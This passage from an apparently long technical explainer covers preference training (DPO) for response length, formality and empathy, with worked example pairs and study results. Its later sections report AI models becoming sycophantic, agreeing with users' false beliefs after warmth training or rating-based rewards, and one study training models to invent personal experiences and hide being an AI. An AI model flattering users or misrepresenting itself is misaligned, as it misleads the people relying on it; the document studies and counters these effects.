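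BA-DPO removed about half of the length that DPO added, while R-DPO removed 77 to 89%, which may be too much. Ferrara and colleagues tested how well each model's implicit reward predicted people's choices on new pairs of responses, with and without a large difference in length. A model that overvalues length predicts better when the lengths differ greatly. DPO's accuracy was 9 to 13 percentage points higher on those pairs than on the others, and BA-DPO's was 0 to 5 points higher. R-DPO's was 4 points lower, which suggests that it had begun to undervalue long responses.

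Their mathematical analysis also shows that a developer cannot tell from the labels alone whether raters are biased towards long responses or long responses really are better. Borisov and colleagues cite research arguing that longer responses win mainly because they contain more information. The developer has to decide how much length is desirable. By default, BA-DPO keeps the reference model's habits, so the default doesn't help a developer who finds that model too wordy.

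### Length control in Olmo 3

The developers of Olmo 3 corrected their preference data by limiting the length difference between chosen and rejected responses to 100 tokens. The pairs labelled by their LLM judge needed this limit almost as much as the delta-learning pairs, because the judge tended to prefer longer responses. Several newer reward models tend to prefer shorter ones, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026). The Olmo 3 team applied the limit only to chat and multi-turn prompts, because long responses help with reasoning tasks.

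To choose the limit, the team built datasets with different limits, trained models on each, and compared benchmark performance with response length. They also read the outputs themselves, in what they call "vibe tests".

*Olmo 3* reports a substantial drop in average length as a result. The shorter model scored lower on benchmarks that reward long answers, particularly the mathematics tests AIME and MATH, but the developers almost always preferred it in their own reading and chose usability over the higher scores. Geng and Lambert (2026), in *Research in the Wild*, mention another symptom of the length bias. A development model did better on hallucination tests but seemed to make things up more often in use.

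The drop in benchmark scores was temporary. After reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better than the uncorrected model, which had started with higher scores. It also trained more steadily, while runs from the uncorrected model tended to show signs of instability earlier. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the team suggests this happened because reinforcement learning limited each response to about 8,000 tokens, and a model that needs fewer tokens per step can fit more useful work within that limit.

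This explanation is a conjecture. The developers also tried a 16,000-token limit for that model, and the scores barely changed, so a lack of space may not have been the main cause. Training could have become steadier because the filter removed something else along with the long responses.

### Pairs that show what to leave out

All these methods reduce a bias towards length. Training for brevity instead aims to make responses shorter than the model's usual ones while keeping what the user needs. A limit of 100 tokens does not achieve this, because the chosen response can still be the longer one in every pair.

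Suppose a customer asks how to return headphones bought last week. The table shows three possible replies.

| Reply | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | Thanks for reaching out! Returning an item can feel like a hassle, so let's walk through it together. You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery. Print the label from your account page, pack the headphones with their charging case and drop the parcel at any post office. We deduct £4 for postage. I hope this helps, and please let me know if you have any other questions! | 70 |
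| Concise | You can return the headphones within 30 days of delivery. Print the label from your account page, pack the headphones with their charging case and drop the parcel at any post office. We deduct £4 for postage. | 37 |
| Incomplete | Print the label from your account page and drop the parcel at any post office. | 15 |

Choosing the concise reply over the padded one makes a good training pair for brevity. Both replies contain the same three sentences, so they differ mainly in how they begin and where they stop. Choosing the incomplete reply over the padded one also rewards brevity, but it teaches the model to leave out the deadline, the charging case and the £4 charge. Judged by length alone, the second pair would seem the stronger example, because its replies differ more in length.

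A developer can decide what to cut by sorting the content of a response into types. The types in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) include the minimal answer, additional information, and three that its prompts for shorter responses are meant to cut: conversational text, repetition and irrelevant material. Whether to keep additional information depends on the prompt. For example, a customer who asks how to return headphones would also want to know about the charge for postage. The style rule should also specify whether an expression of sympathy counts as conversational text.

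Not every length correction suits pairs whose chosen response is shorter. R-DPO gives these pairs more weight, but LD-DPO discounts the end of the longer response, where the closing padding is. This problem may be small, since in tests on general data, discounting only the rejected responses still shortened the output from 393 tokens with DPO to 351. Plain or length-normalised DPO is the simpler choice when the pairs already favour brevity.

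A developer who has concise examples but no rejected responses can use SFT instead of DPO. *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation* (2026) does this for clinical answers. It gives extra weight to the token that ends the response and links this weight to a length budget.

### When responses become too short

If every preference pair favours the shorter response, DPO can make a model's responses too short, much as it overshot in Geng and colleagues' experiment with headings. The model may first drop greetings, then useful explanations, and finally facts that the user needs.

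In the R-DPO run that collapsed to 138 tokens, the share of responses with Markdown rose to 70%, higher than under ordinary DPO. Ferrara and colleagues interpret this as the training pressure shifting from length to formatting, since the raters had favoured both.

Pressure to be brief can also change a response's grammar, making it harder to read even if it keeps every fact. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) trained models with a length penalty on prompts that allowed either a shorter or a longer construction. Without a KL penalty, every run with a length penalty ended up always using the shorter construction. Adding a KL penalty made the change more gradual. The habit spread to similar constructions that were not in the training data, but to only one of four less similar ones, and then only without the KL penalty.

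The best protection is to include pairs in which the longer response is chosen. In the headphones example, the developer would also choose the concise reply over the shorter, incomplete one. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, length alone no longer predicts the label, and the model has to learn the difference between padding and content. Pairs that have a thorough response chosen for a prompt that needs a long answer, such as a request for a full explanation, also help.

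A model's average response length can also fall because it refuses more often. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) measured both effects in models that answer questions about images. Shorter answers accounted for at least 98% of the reduction, and refusals for at most 1.8%. The developer of a chat model should make the same comparison and count how many responses still contain every required fact.

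Similar problems arise with reasoning traces, which some models write before they answer. Researchers usually shorten these with reinforcement learning, where a program can check whether the answer is still correct. One method in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) samples many attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest or those with the most reward per token. *QLPO* (2026) found that giving long correct attempts a third of the usual preference worked well, but warned that dropping them all may discard useful reasoning. Chat responses have no such automatic check, so shortening them is riskier.

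### Following a stated length limit

Often no single length is right. A reply on a watch should be shorter than one on a laptop, and some users want more detail than others. The developer can train the model to follow a length limit in the prompt instead of training it toward one fixed length.

Large models may not need training to be concise. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), an instruction to be brief cut the median response of large models from 197 tokens to 78, a reduction of 60%. Small models shortened theirs by only 15%, so they have more to gain from training. Precise limits are harder to follow than a general request. When *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gave models a maximum number of words, GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time, exceeded it in almost half of its responses.

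That paper's training method adds word limits to ordinary preference pairs. It discards pairs whose responses differ in length by fewer than 10 words and makes two new pairs from each of the others, adding an instruction such as "Answer the following instruction using 110 words or less."

Suppose the original chosen response has 140 words and the rejected one has 80. The two new pairs are:

| Limit in the prompt | How the method sets it | Chosen | Rejected |
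|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | Longer response plus 10 | 140 words | 80 words |
| 110 words | Random, between the two lengths | 80 words | 140 words |

Both responses fit the 150-word limit, so the original preference stands. Under the 110-word limit, the longer response, which was originally chosen, is too long and loses. Had the shorter response been chosen originally, it would have won under both limits. Because the same response can win under one limit and lose under another, the model has to use the instruction to predict the label.

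The researchers made 5,954 such pairs from 3,200 originals and trained on both sets so that the model would also handle prompts without a limit. They report fewer violations of the limit and higher overall win rates than existing models.

When the length limit reverses a pair, the new chosen response is one that people originally judged to be worse, and it may be short because it omits something. A developer can avoid this by writing a shorter but complete version for each limit and using that as the chosen response. When a limit is too tight to fit everything the user needs, the style rule should set an order of priority for the facts, and the chosen response should follow it.

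## Training for formality or informality

No single count measures formality the way a word count measures length. Readers infer formality from many small choices in the writing, so a developer has to decide which of them matter before building preference pairs.

### Markers of register in English

The main markers in chat responses are:

- contractions ("it's" or "it is")
- pronouns ("you can return it" or "customers may return the item")
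- word choice ("fix" or "resolve", "so" or "therefore")
- sentence length, since formal sentences tend to be longer
- greetings and sign-offs ("Hi there!" or "Good afternoon")
- emojis, slang and exclamation marks, which are rare in formal text

Yu and colleagues base their three levels on Francis Heylighen's theory that formal text has more nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles, while informal text has more pronouns, verbs and interjections. Informal text relies more on the situation for its meaning. For example, "You can drop it there" only makes sense to someone who knows what "it" and "there" refer to, while "Customers may return headphones at any post office" makes sense on its own.

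*Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns markers of formality into rules for testing personal assistants. A casual reply has at least two colloquial markers, such as contractions or idioms, and no opening formula or sign-off. A formal reply has no contractions, at least one connective such as "therefore", and a conventional opening or closing line. A "consultative" reply falls between the two, with at most one colloquial marker and an offer or a choice for the user.

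### Languages with grammatical formality

An English letter can contain one contraction and still be formal. In German, however, a writer who addresses the reader must choose between the formal "Sie" and the informal "du", and verbs and possessives have to match. "Bitte leeren Sie Ihren Cache" and "Leere bitte deinen Cache" both mean "Please clear your cache", but a reply that uses "Sie" in one sentence and "deinen" in the next is wrong in either register.

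Japanese marks politeness in verb endings. For example, "okurimasu" and the plainer "okuru" both mean "I will send it". Korean uses sentence endings to mark politeness. *LoCar* (2026), an evaluation of in-car assistants, notes that Korean traditionally has six speech levels and tests the three most common today.

In a test described in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation* (2026), a German or Spanish translation counts as formal only if it contains at least one of the marked formal phrases and none of the informal ones. Small error rates add up under this rule. If a model picks the right form 99% of the time, about 11% of replies that need 12 such forms will contain a mistake, assuming the errors are independent. Models tend to repeat a form they have already used, so the errors may cluster in fewer replies.

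The right level of formality for a situation also depends on the language. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (2026) reports that when the prompt named a level of formality, the open model Gemma 3 27B produced it in 95% of translations. When the prompt instead described two people who had just met on a public forum, only 7.4% of the German translations and 2.1% of the Spanish ones were formal. German and Spanish speakers address strangers online informally, whereas Hindi and Japanese have grammatical forms that show deference to strangers. A style rule for several languages should therefore name the exact forms, such as the German "Sie", instead of asking for a formal tone.

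Some German pairs should have a rejected response with a single wrong pronoun, since that is the mistake to prevent. Training on two almost identical responses increases the risk that both become less likely, so the dataset also needs pairs that differ more.

### A pair that changes only the register

OpenAI's guide gives three example pairs for an organisation that wants professional responses. In one, a user asks how to fix an error. The chosen response says to clear the cache, check the internet connection and then follow a support guide. The rejected response is "Just reboot it, I guess. If it doesn't work, you're on your own!" In another, the rejected response tells a customer who wants to review a product to "just scribble something".

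In all three pairs, the formal response gives clear directions and the casual one gives almost none. A model could rank every pair correctly by helpfulness alone and learn little about formality. A company that wanted a casual tone and swapped the preferred and rejected labels would train its model to be unhelpful.

In this corrected pair, both replies give the same steps in the same order:

| Mark | Response | Words |
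|---|---|---|
| Chosen | Good afternoon. To resolve error X101, please clear your cache and then verify your internet connection. If the error persists, please consult the X101 guide on the Support page. | 29 |
| Rejected | Hi there! To fix error X101, just clear your cache and then check your internet connection. If it's still there, head to the X101 guide on the Support page. | 29 |

The replies differ in their greetings, verbs, contractions and punctuation, all of which are part of register. A casual brand can swap which reply is marked as preferred without losing content. The audit for unintended differences can then check that the whole dataset is equally balanced.

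Making a text more or less formal can easily change its meaning. One of Yu and colleagues' models turned "good god how old are you" into "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question", which no longer addresses the person or expresses surprise. When they checked formality rewrites with a sentiment classifier, the sentiment had shifted in 14% to 24.5% of cases, depending on the type of text. Added hedging is a particular danger in customer service, where changing "This will delete your photos" to "Some loss of data may occur" would obscure the warning. Developers should therefore check that the two responses express the same certainty, as well as the same facts and figures.

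An automatic similarity score can miss differences in content between formal and casual responses. In *ConvoDrift*, Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues (2026) built pairs of these responses from 15,727 synthetic conversations and discarded pairs with a semantic similarity below 0.6. In one conversation they print, the original tweet about recovery ends by encouraging the reader, but the formal rewrite omits the encouragement. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to leave out encouragement when writing formally.

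### Experiments on formal and conversational responses

There is little direct evidence on DPO and formality. The closest experiment is in *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models*, where Çalık and Akkus (2025) trained three models to prefer conversational responses to formal ones. Llama 3 405B wrote the questions, and Llama 3 70B answered each one twice, once under a casual system prompt and once under a formal one. This gave 10,884 pairs on 256 topics. They trained with LoRA adapters, a beta of 0.1 and one pass over the data, which took two to four hours per model on two A100 GPUs.

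People then compared responses from the trained and original models, with emojis removed, and chose the more human-like one. They cast 2,000 votes. The table also shows changes in benchmark scores, in points.

| Model | Votes for the trained version | Instruction-following | Average of five other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 89.6% | −9.1 | −0.02 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89.5% | −3.0 | +0.36 |
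| Mistral Nemo 12B | 79.6% | −9.3 | +1.07 |

The votes show a large change in manner, but not how much of that change was in formality. Under the casual system prompt, the model also had to use jokes, personal stories, opinions, sympathy and follow-up questions, and avoid mentioning that it was an AI. Under the formal prompt, it had to give neutral answers without opinions. In a pair about meditation, the chosen response includes an invented experience ("I've been there too"). Çalık and Akkus note that the original models often included disclaimers about being a language model, so voters may have recognised the more human-like response from that alone. Most voters were high school students and non-native speakers of English.

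One rejected response in the printed data may also belong to a different question. It explains that the model does not watch films, but the question it is paired with asks about a daily routine.

Çalık and Akkus conclude that training caused no noticeable loss in accuracy, because the average over all six benchmarks fell by at most 1.2 points. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a required format, and a 9-point drop on it would matter to most developers. Chatty additions may explain such a drop by breaking strict format requests, but the experiment did not test this.

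*HAL* (2026) also uses DPO to make conversations more human-like, but it samples several dialogues for each prompt and ranks them with a human-likeness score. That score also covers more than register.

*We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer comparison between DPO and SFT. It studies taarof, a Persian system of ritual courtesy in which, for example, a passenger is expected to insist on paying when a taxi driver says the ride is free. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 532 examples from 345 scenarios and tested it on 105 other scenarios. The percentages imply that taarof was expected in 78 of the test scenarios and out of place in 27.

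| Method | Correct where taarof is expected | Correct where it is out of place |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 63.0% |
| 12 examples in the prompt | 57.6% | – |
| SFT | 59.0% | 77.8% |
| DPO | 79.5% | 70.4% |

Native speakers scored 81.8% where taarof was expected. DPO got 16 more of these scenarios right than SFT did, and two fewer of those where taarof was not expected, too small a difference to show that it overused the ritual. GPT-4 had written some of the training examples and also judged the responses, but it compared each response with a stated expectation and agreed with human labels in 94% of 50 checked cases. Taarof concerns politeness rather than formality, but the result suggests that a few hundred scenarios can teach a model when a social convention applies.

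Yu and colleagues' experiments show how much the definition of "formal" matters. They used SFT to train GPT-4.1 nano, a small commercial model, to rewrite sentences, and measured its F1 score, where 1 is perfect. Before training, the model scored 0.66 on making informal sentences formal. Training on the older dataset, in which most "formal" sentences are merely tidy, reduced the score to 0.06. Training on sentences that GPT-4o had rewritten to fit a strict definition raised it to 0.88. GPT-4o also did the scoring, which favours the new data, but training on weak examples of formality was clearly worse than no training.

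### How to score formality

Trained classifiers are fast, but they reproduce the standards of their training labels. A classifier that Yu and colleagues tested labelled 91.1% of the older dataset's formal sentences as formal, although most of those that GPT-4o rechecked had failed the strict definition. In their test on sentences that human raters had found very formal or very informal, an English classifier was right 91.2% of the time and GPT-4o 98%, but a multilingual classifier labelled every sentence as formal. A developer should try any classifier on obvious slang before trusting it.

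Formality classifiers can also mislead when developers use them to measure something other than formality. Umucu and colleagues used one to assess politeness and interpreted higher scores as a more respectful tone. But "Your request is denied" is more formal than "Thanks so much for waiting!" and less polite. Politeness classifiers have similar limits. In the taarof study, one rated 84.5% of Llama 3's responses as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the same responses met Persian expectations.

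Surface counts are easy to inspect and take little compute, but their rules can be too narrow. The formal reply about error X101 contains no connective like "therefore", so it would fail Li and colleagues' rule. Counting is more useful in German, where pronouns mark formality, though "Sie" at the start of a sentence can also mean "she" or "they".

LLM judges can apply a written definition, but their reliability varies by language. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026) compared GPT-4o mini's formality scores with human ratings. The correlation was 0.80 in German, 0.77 in English, 0.47 in Hebrew and 0.37 in Russian. These figures are rough because there were only 30 texts per language. The true correlation for Russian could be between about 0 and 0.64. The human raters also agreed with each other less in Hebrew (0.62) than in English (0.81).

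A judge may also have its own preference. Kotalawala and colleagues asked four models to choose between formal and casual responses on behalf of five personas, and the models chose the formal response 54% to 60% of the time. The researchers treat 50% as neutral. However, three of the personas, including "Calm & Careful", tended to agree with one another and plausibly favour formal text. If those three always preferred the formal response and the other two never did, an unbiased judge would choose it 60% of the time.

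The methods fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine a few counts with a judge given a written definition, and to have native speakers rate a sample in each language.

### One register or the user's

Research has not found one best register for chatbots. In studies that Li and colleagues review, people found an informal customer-service chatbot warmer but did not rate the interaction better overall. They rated it higher when the style matched how they expected to be addressed. When people could set a chatbot's formality, they chose, on average, a level between informal and moderately formal. Their choices varied with the application, but age, gender and job role did not predict them. This favours setting the register for each product and situation instead of guessing it from who the user is.

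A model that should keep one register needs preference pairs whose prompts vary in register, because models tend to imitate their users. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models continue existing conversations and found strong imitation, though generally less in larger and instruction-tuned models. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more often a speaker uses a type of word right after the other speaker has used it. For common function words, such as pronouns and articles, the increase was 6.8 percentage points for ChatGPT and 3.5 for its users. The conversations were with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the study did not measure formality directly.

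To match the user's register, the model needs pairs in which the same two replies change places:

| Customer's message | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| hey my parcels still not here, whats up with that | It's running late and should be with you on Friday. | The parcel has been delayed and should arrive on Friday. |
| Good morning. My parcel has not arrived. Could you please advise? | The parcel has been delayed and should arrive on Friday. | It's running late and should be with you on Friday. |

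Each reply is chosen in one row and rejected in the other, so the model can only predict which reply is chosen from the customer's message. To train the model to always reply formally instead, the developer would choose the formal reply in both rows.

The customer messages need to be realistic. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found that simulated users wrote mostly in a formal style, while real people used formal and conversational language about equally. Prompts written by a model may therefore include too few casual messages. In Kotalawala and colleagues' conversations, the register changes only when the user asks, so a model trained on them learns to follow such requests rather than to notice how someone writes.

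There should also be a limit to how closely the model matches a user's style. The scoring guide in *LikeBench* (2025) gives full marks to a reply that answers "lmao" with slang, abbreviations and "xD", and only a middling score to one with contractions and clean grammar. A bank would probably prefer the cleaner reply. It can include training pairs in which the preferred reply uses clean, casual English instead of imitated slang, and pairs in which the preferred reply stays calm and plain on serious subjects even when the customer jokes.

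A developer could also let users request a level of formality, but prompting alone may not be enough for small models. *GenCtrl* (2026) prompted models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to write stories at a given level of formality and gave them feedback after each attempt. All of them tended to write formally at first, and some still overshot the target after feedback that stated both the requested and the actual level. Larger models were easier to control. A developer could adapt the method used for word limits by putting the requested level in the prompt and marking the response closest to that level as preferred, but none of these studies tested DPO for this purpose.

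## Training for empathy without training agreement

Comforting replies often express agreement too, so preference pairs for empathy can easily train a model to do both. A developer who wants comfort without agreement has to separate the two in the data, then test whether the trained model also separates them.

### The parts of an empathetic reply

Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, divide empathetic support into three parts:

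- Affective empathy recognises and validates the user's emotion, without exaggerated or formulaic displays.
- Cognitive empathy grasps how the user sees the situation and helps to clarify it.
- Proactive empathy helps the user to act, which takes more than advice or general encouragement.

A developer can turn these into four contrasts for preference pairs. The examples below reuse the birthday present that will arrive on Friday, a day after the party. The two replies in each pair should differ only in the sentences shown.

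| What the pair trains | In the chosen response | In the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the feeling | That's a real disappointment so close to the party. | These things happen. |
| Fitting the reply to the situation | Friday is too late for the party, so you'll need another present. | We understand that delays can be inconvenient. |
| Offering help | If you cancel now, you'll get a full refund and can buy something else. | I'm sure the party will be lovely anyway! |
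| Not overdoing it | I'm sorry it won't be there in time. | I'm heartbroken for you. I can't imagine how devastating this is. |

Without pairs of the fourth kind, more sympathy would usually win, and DPO's loss sets no limit on how much the model should add.

Because a user's needs change during a conversation, Huang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with scoring criteria that changed at every turn. Their models beat earlier methods on three empathy tests under each of three LLM judges, but the size of the gain varied by judge. On one test, the top score rose from 52 with earlier methods to 96 with theirs when DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the judge, and from 25 to 38 when GPT-5.5 was. They did not test DPO.

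If an LLM judge selects the pairs, small differences in its empathy scores mean little. Kumar and colleagues had 150 people compare conversations that models had already scored. The people's rankings agreed well with the models' overall, with a correlation of 0.85, but when the scores differed by only one point, people preferred the higher-scored conversation 51% of the time, no better than chance.

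### EmPO and its place in 2026

*EmPO* (Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues, 2024) reports an early DPO experiment on empathy. The experiment used EmpatheticDialogues, a set of 25,000 conversations between people, each labelled with one of 32 emotions. The chosen response was the original human reply, and the rejected response was a random reply from a conversation labelled with the opposite emotion.

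They trained Zephyr-7B with SFT on the conversations, then with DPO for three passes at a beta of 0.05, drawing new rejected replies for each pass. They used an automatic metric to measure the gap in empathy between the model's replies and the human ones, based on emotional reactions, explorations and interpretations.

| Version | Emotional reactions | Explorations | Interpretations | Average length (characters) |
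|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.120 | 1.441 | 0.603 | 152 |
| Untrained, with a length limit | 1.090 | 0.660 | 0.613 | 75 |
| SFT | 0.945 | 0.647 | 0.726 | 55 |
| SFT and DPO | 0.588 | 0.720 | 0.796 | 63 |

DPO brought emotional reactions much closer to the human level, but left the other two categories slightly further from it than SFT had. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only slightly, from 58.8% before training to 58.4% after.

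Raters with an education in psychology or social work found the untrained model the most empathetic, though its replies were more than twice as long as the DPO model's, which probably helped. The DPO model did as well as or better than the length-limited version on most questions. The raters also scored the original human replies below the models' replies, so the human replies may have been poor training targets. Every rejected reply came from a different conversation than the prompt, so the model could learn to avoid off-topic replies without learning anything about emotion.

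In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) rebuilt EmPO on Mistral 7B as a baseline for their own method. In blind comparisons, annotators preferred the new method 54 times and EmPO 39 times, and were neutral 27 times. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Jin and colleagues also found that stock phrases and very short replies made up 2% of the untrained model's output, 26% after SFT and 14% with EmPO, so training on this dataset seems to make replies more generic, though less so with DPO.

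### Doctors' answers and Reddit votes

In *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems*, Tsai and Chen (2025) used GPT-4o mini to rewrite about 50,000 exchanges so that the patient expressed an emotion such as fear or distrust and the doctor soothed it while keeping the medical information. The soothing rewrites were the chosen responses, and real doctors' online answers were the rejected ones. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, for one pass over the data.

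| Version | Emotion score | Word overlap with doctors' answers (BLEU-1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.54 | 12.8 |
| Untrained, prompted for emotional replies | 0.64 | 12.3 |
| SFT | 0.64 | 27.3 |
| DPO | 0.67 | 23.8 |

DPO produced the most emotional replies, but they had less word overlap with the doctors' answers than the SFT replies did. Word overlap is a weak measure of medical content, but one of the printed examples shows the same trade-off. A patient describes burning pain in the feet and asks whether a test could show nerve damage. The SFT reply suggests a nerve disorder as the cause and recommends a neurologist and a scan. The DPO reply names no cause or test, offers an appointment and tells the patient not to worry.

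In another example, the DPO model's reply includes a promise to prescribe HIV medication, which a chatbot cannot do. The SFT model's reply to the patient also contains a mistake: "not everyone with HIV will develop HIV".

The pairs have unintended differences. A model wrote all the chosen responses, which were probably longer as well as warmer because the doctors often answered very briefly. Only language models scored empathy, so the study does not show whether patients would feel comforted.

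Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026), in *LLUMI*, did ask people. They trained Mistral 7B to draft replies to posts in r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support community. After SFT on 42,503 well-rated comments, they ran DPO on 4,390 pairs. The chosen responses were highly rated comments, and the rejected ones were either poorly rated comments or drafts from the SFT model. Crowd workers then rated replies from three sources:

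| Quality | Reddit comment | GPT-5 nano | DPO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Actionability | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |

The DPO model clearly beat the Reddit comments. Its small lead over GPT-5 nano in empathy could be due to chance, but it scored lower on actionability by a statistically significant margin. As in the medical study, the replies were better at offering comfort than practical help.

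Kim and colleagues then built 675 new pairs from the ratings and ran DPO again. The final model's ratings were within about 1% of GPT-5 nano's on average. Its replies averaged 331 words, up from 239 after the first round, while GPT-5 nano's averaged 155. The extra length may account for some of its success. The raters saw no replies from the untrained or SFT versions of Mistral, so their ratings can't show how much DPO contributed.

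All these experiments scored how comforting or useful the replies were. They did not measure how often a model agreed with something false.

### What warmth training did to accuracy

The main evidence on whether training for empathy also trains agreement comes from SFT, not DPO. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) trained five models to write more warmly: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

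The researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT, containing 3,667 responses, and had GPT-4o rewrite each response in a warmer style. The rewrites could add empathy, informal wording, validating language and words such as "we", but had to keep the meaning and the facts. The researchers compared a sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They then trained models on the rewrites and tested each one after two passes over the data.

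The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the test. The warm models did worse on all four tests:

| Test | Subject | Average increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| MedQA | Medicine | 8.6 |

Warmth training added 7.43 percentage points to the error rate, after controlling for the test and the model. If a model's error rate rose by that much from 10%, to 17.43%, it would make 74% more errors. Across the tests, the average relative increase was 60.3%. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 percentage points, which is above the 7.43-point average.

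Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks or wrong beliefs to the questions. The next table shows how much the warm models' error rate exceeded the original models' in each case.

| Message | Difference in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 7.43 |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| With an emotion (average of anger, happiness and sadness) | 8.87 |
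| With sadness | 11.9 |
| With a wrong belief | 11 |
| With a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness widened the gap by 60%, while anger and happiness had no significant effect. A warm model is therefore least reliable with sad users, who are among the most likely to need its warmth.

Several checks address other explanations for the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and school mathematics, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often. Their responses were shorter, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect to 6.99 points.

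In the most important check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning on these conversations therefore did not cause the losses by itself. But the researchers acknowledge that the cold rewrites may differ from the warm ones in more than warmth.

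Asking for warmth in a system prompt caused similar but smaller and less consistent accuracy losses in the same three models. When the user stated a wrong belief, accuracy fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. A developer who uses a prompt instead of training still needs to check accuracy.

### An objection from a neutral control

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused much of the decline. They collected 15,870 conversations from the same public source and trained each model on three versions: the original replies, warm rewrites, and rewrites with a tone suited to the subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on TruthfulQA.

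| Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm rewrites | Tone suited to subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |

The original replies did at least as much harm as the warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to a mismatch between the conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which are mostly single questions.

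The two studies compare different things, so this result may not contradict the cold control. Shi and colleagues trained on unedited replies from older versions of ChatGPT, whereas GPT-4o wrote both the warm and the cold versions for the *Nature* study. Imitating weaker replies could lower accuracy whatever their tone. These TruthfulQA questions also contain no sadness or wrong belief, the conditions in which warmth did the most harm.

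Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone does matter under pressure. GPT-4o answered the same 4,803 prompts twice, once always warmly and once in a tone suited to the task. They then trained three models on each set of answers and measured honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressed. Training on the warm answers lowered all three models' scores, by 9 to 23 points. Training on the answers with task-suited tones lowered two models' scores by 6 to 8 points and raised the third's by 20.

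### How far the finding carries over to DPO

If a developer reused the *Nature* data for DPO, with each warm rewrite as the chosen response and the original as the rejected one, the facts that both share would largely cancel out in the loss. Rewrites that changed only the tone might therefore do less damage than they would in SFT, but DPO would still reinforce any agreement that the rewriting added.

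Suppose that when a user has a false belief, 20% of the warm rewrites and 5% of the original replies agree with it. SFT would move the model towards agreeing 20% of the time. Under the density-ratio formula, which assumes independent draws, DPO would multiply the odds of agreement by (0.20/0.05) ÷ (0.80/0.95) = 4.75 at a beta of 1, so a model that agreed 5% of the time would also reach 20%. At a beta of 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds by almost 6 million, and the model would agree nearly every time. Real runs stop long before reaching that optimum, but they can still make the model agree more often than the warm rewrites do.

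The available DPO results are inconsistent. DPO on OLMo 3's neutral-looking data increased sycophancy more than SFT on the same chosen responses. The caregiver models in *Empathy by Design* scored higher on correctness after DPO, though some of that paper's figures are unreliable. A "loving" persona trained with DPO had mixed results on TruthfulQA.

Neither that persona nor the *Nature* study shows whether training for empathy with DPO also trains agreement. The *Nature* study used a different training method, and plain TruthfulQA questions do not test how a model responds to a sad user who states a false belief. A direct test would train the same model on the same rewrites with SFT and with DPO, then ask both versions the questions with and without a user's emotions and false beliefs added.

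### When users' ratings reward flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model flattering. The company said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also noted that user feedback can favour agreeable responses.

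That was reinforcement learning, but the same ratings could also label preference pairs, much as Kim and colleagues used Reddit votes. A user who holds a false belief may well give a thumbs-down to the reply that corrects it. In cases where the user was wrong, a developer should therefore have someone who knows the facts label the pair instead of using the user's rating.

### Pairs that separate comfort from agreement

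The most direct remedy is a preference pair in which both replies comfort the user but only one agrees with them. Suppose a shop accepts returns for 30 days and a customer writes, "My dad died last month and I forgot about these headphones. I've had them 45 days, but you give everyone 60 days to return things, right?"

| Mark | Response | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen | I'm so sorry about your father. With all that going on, anyone could lose track of a return. The return period is 30 days, so it ended two weeks ago. Our support team can tell you whether an exception is possible. | 41 |
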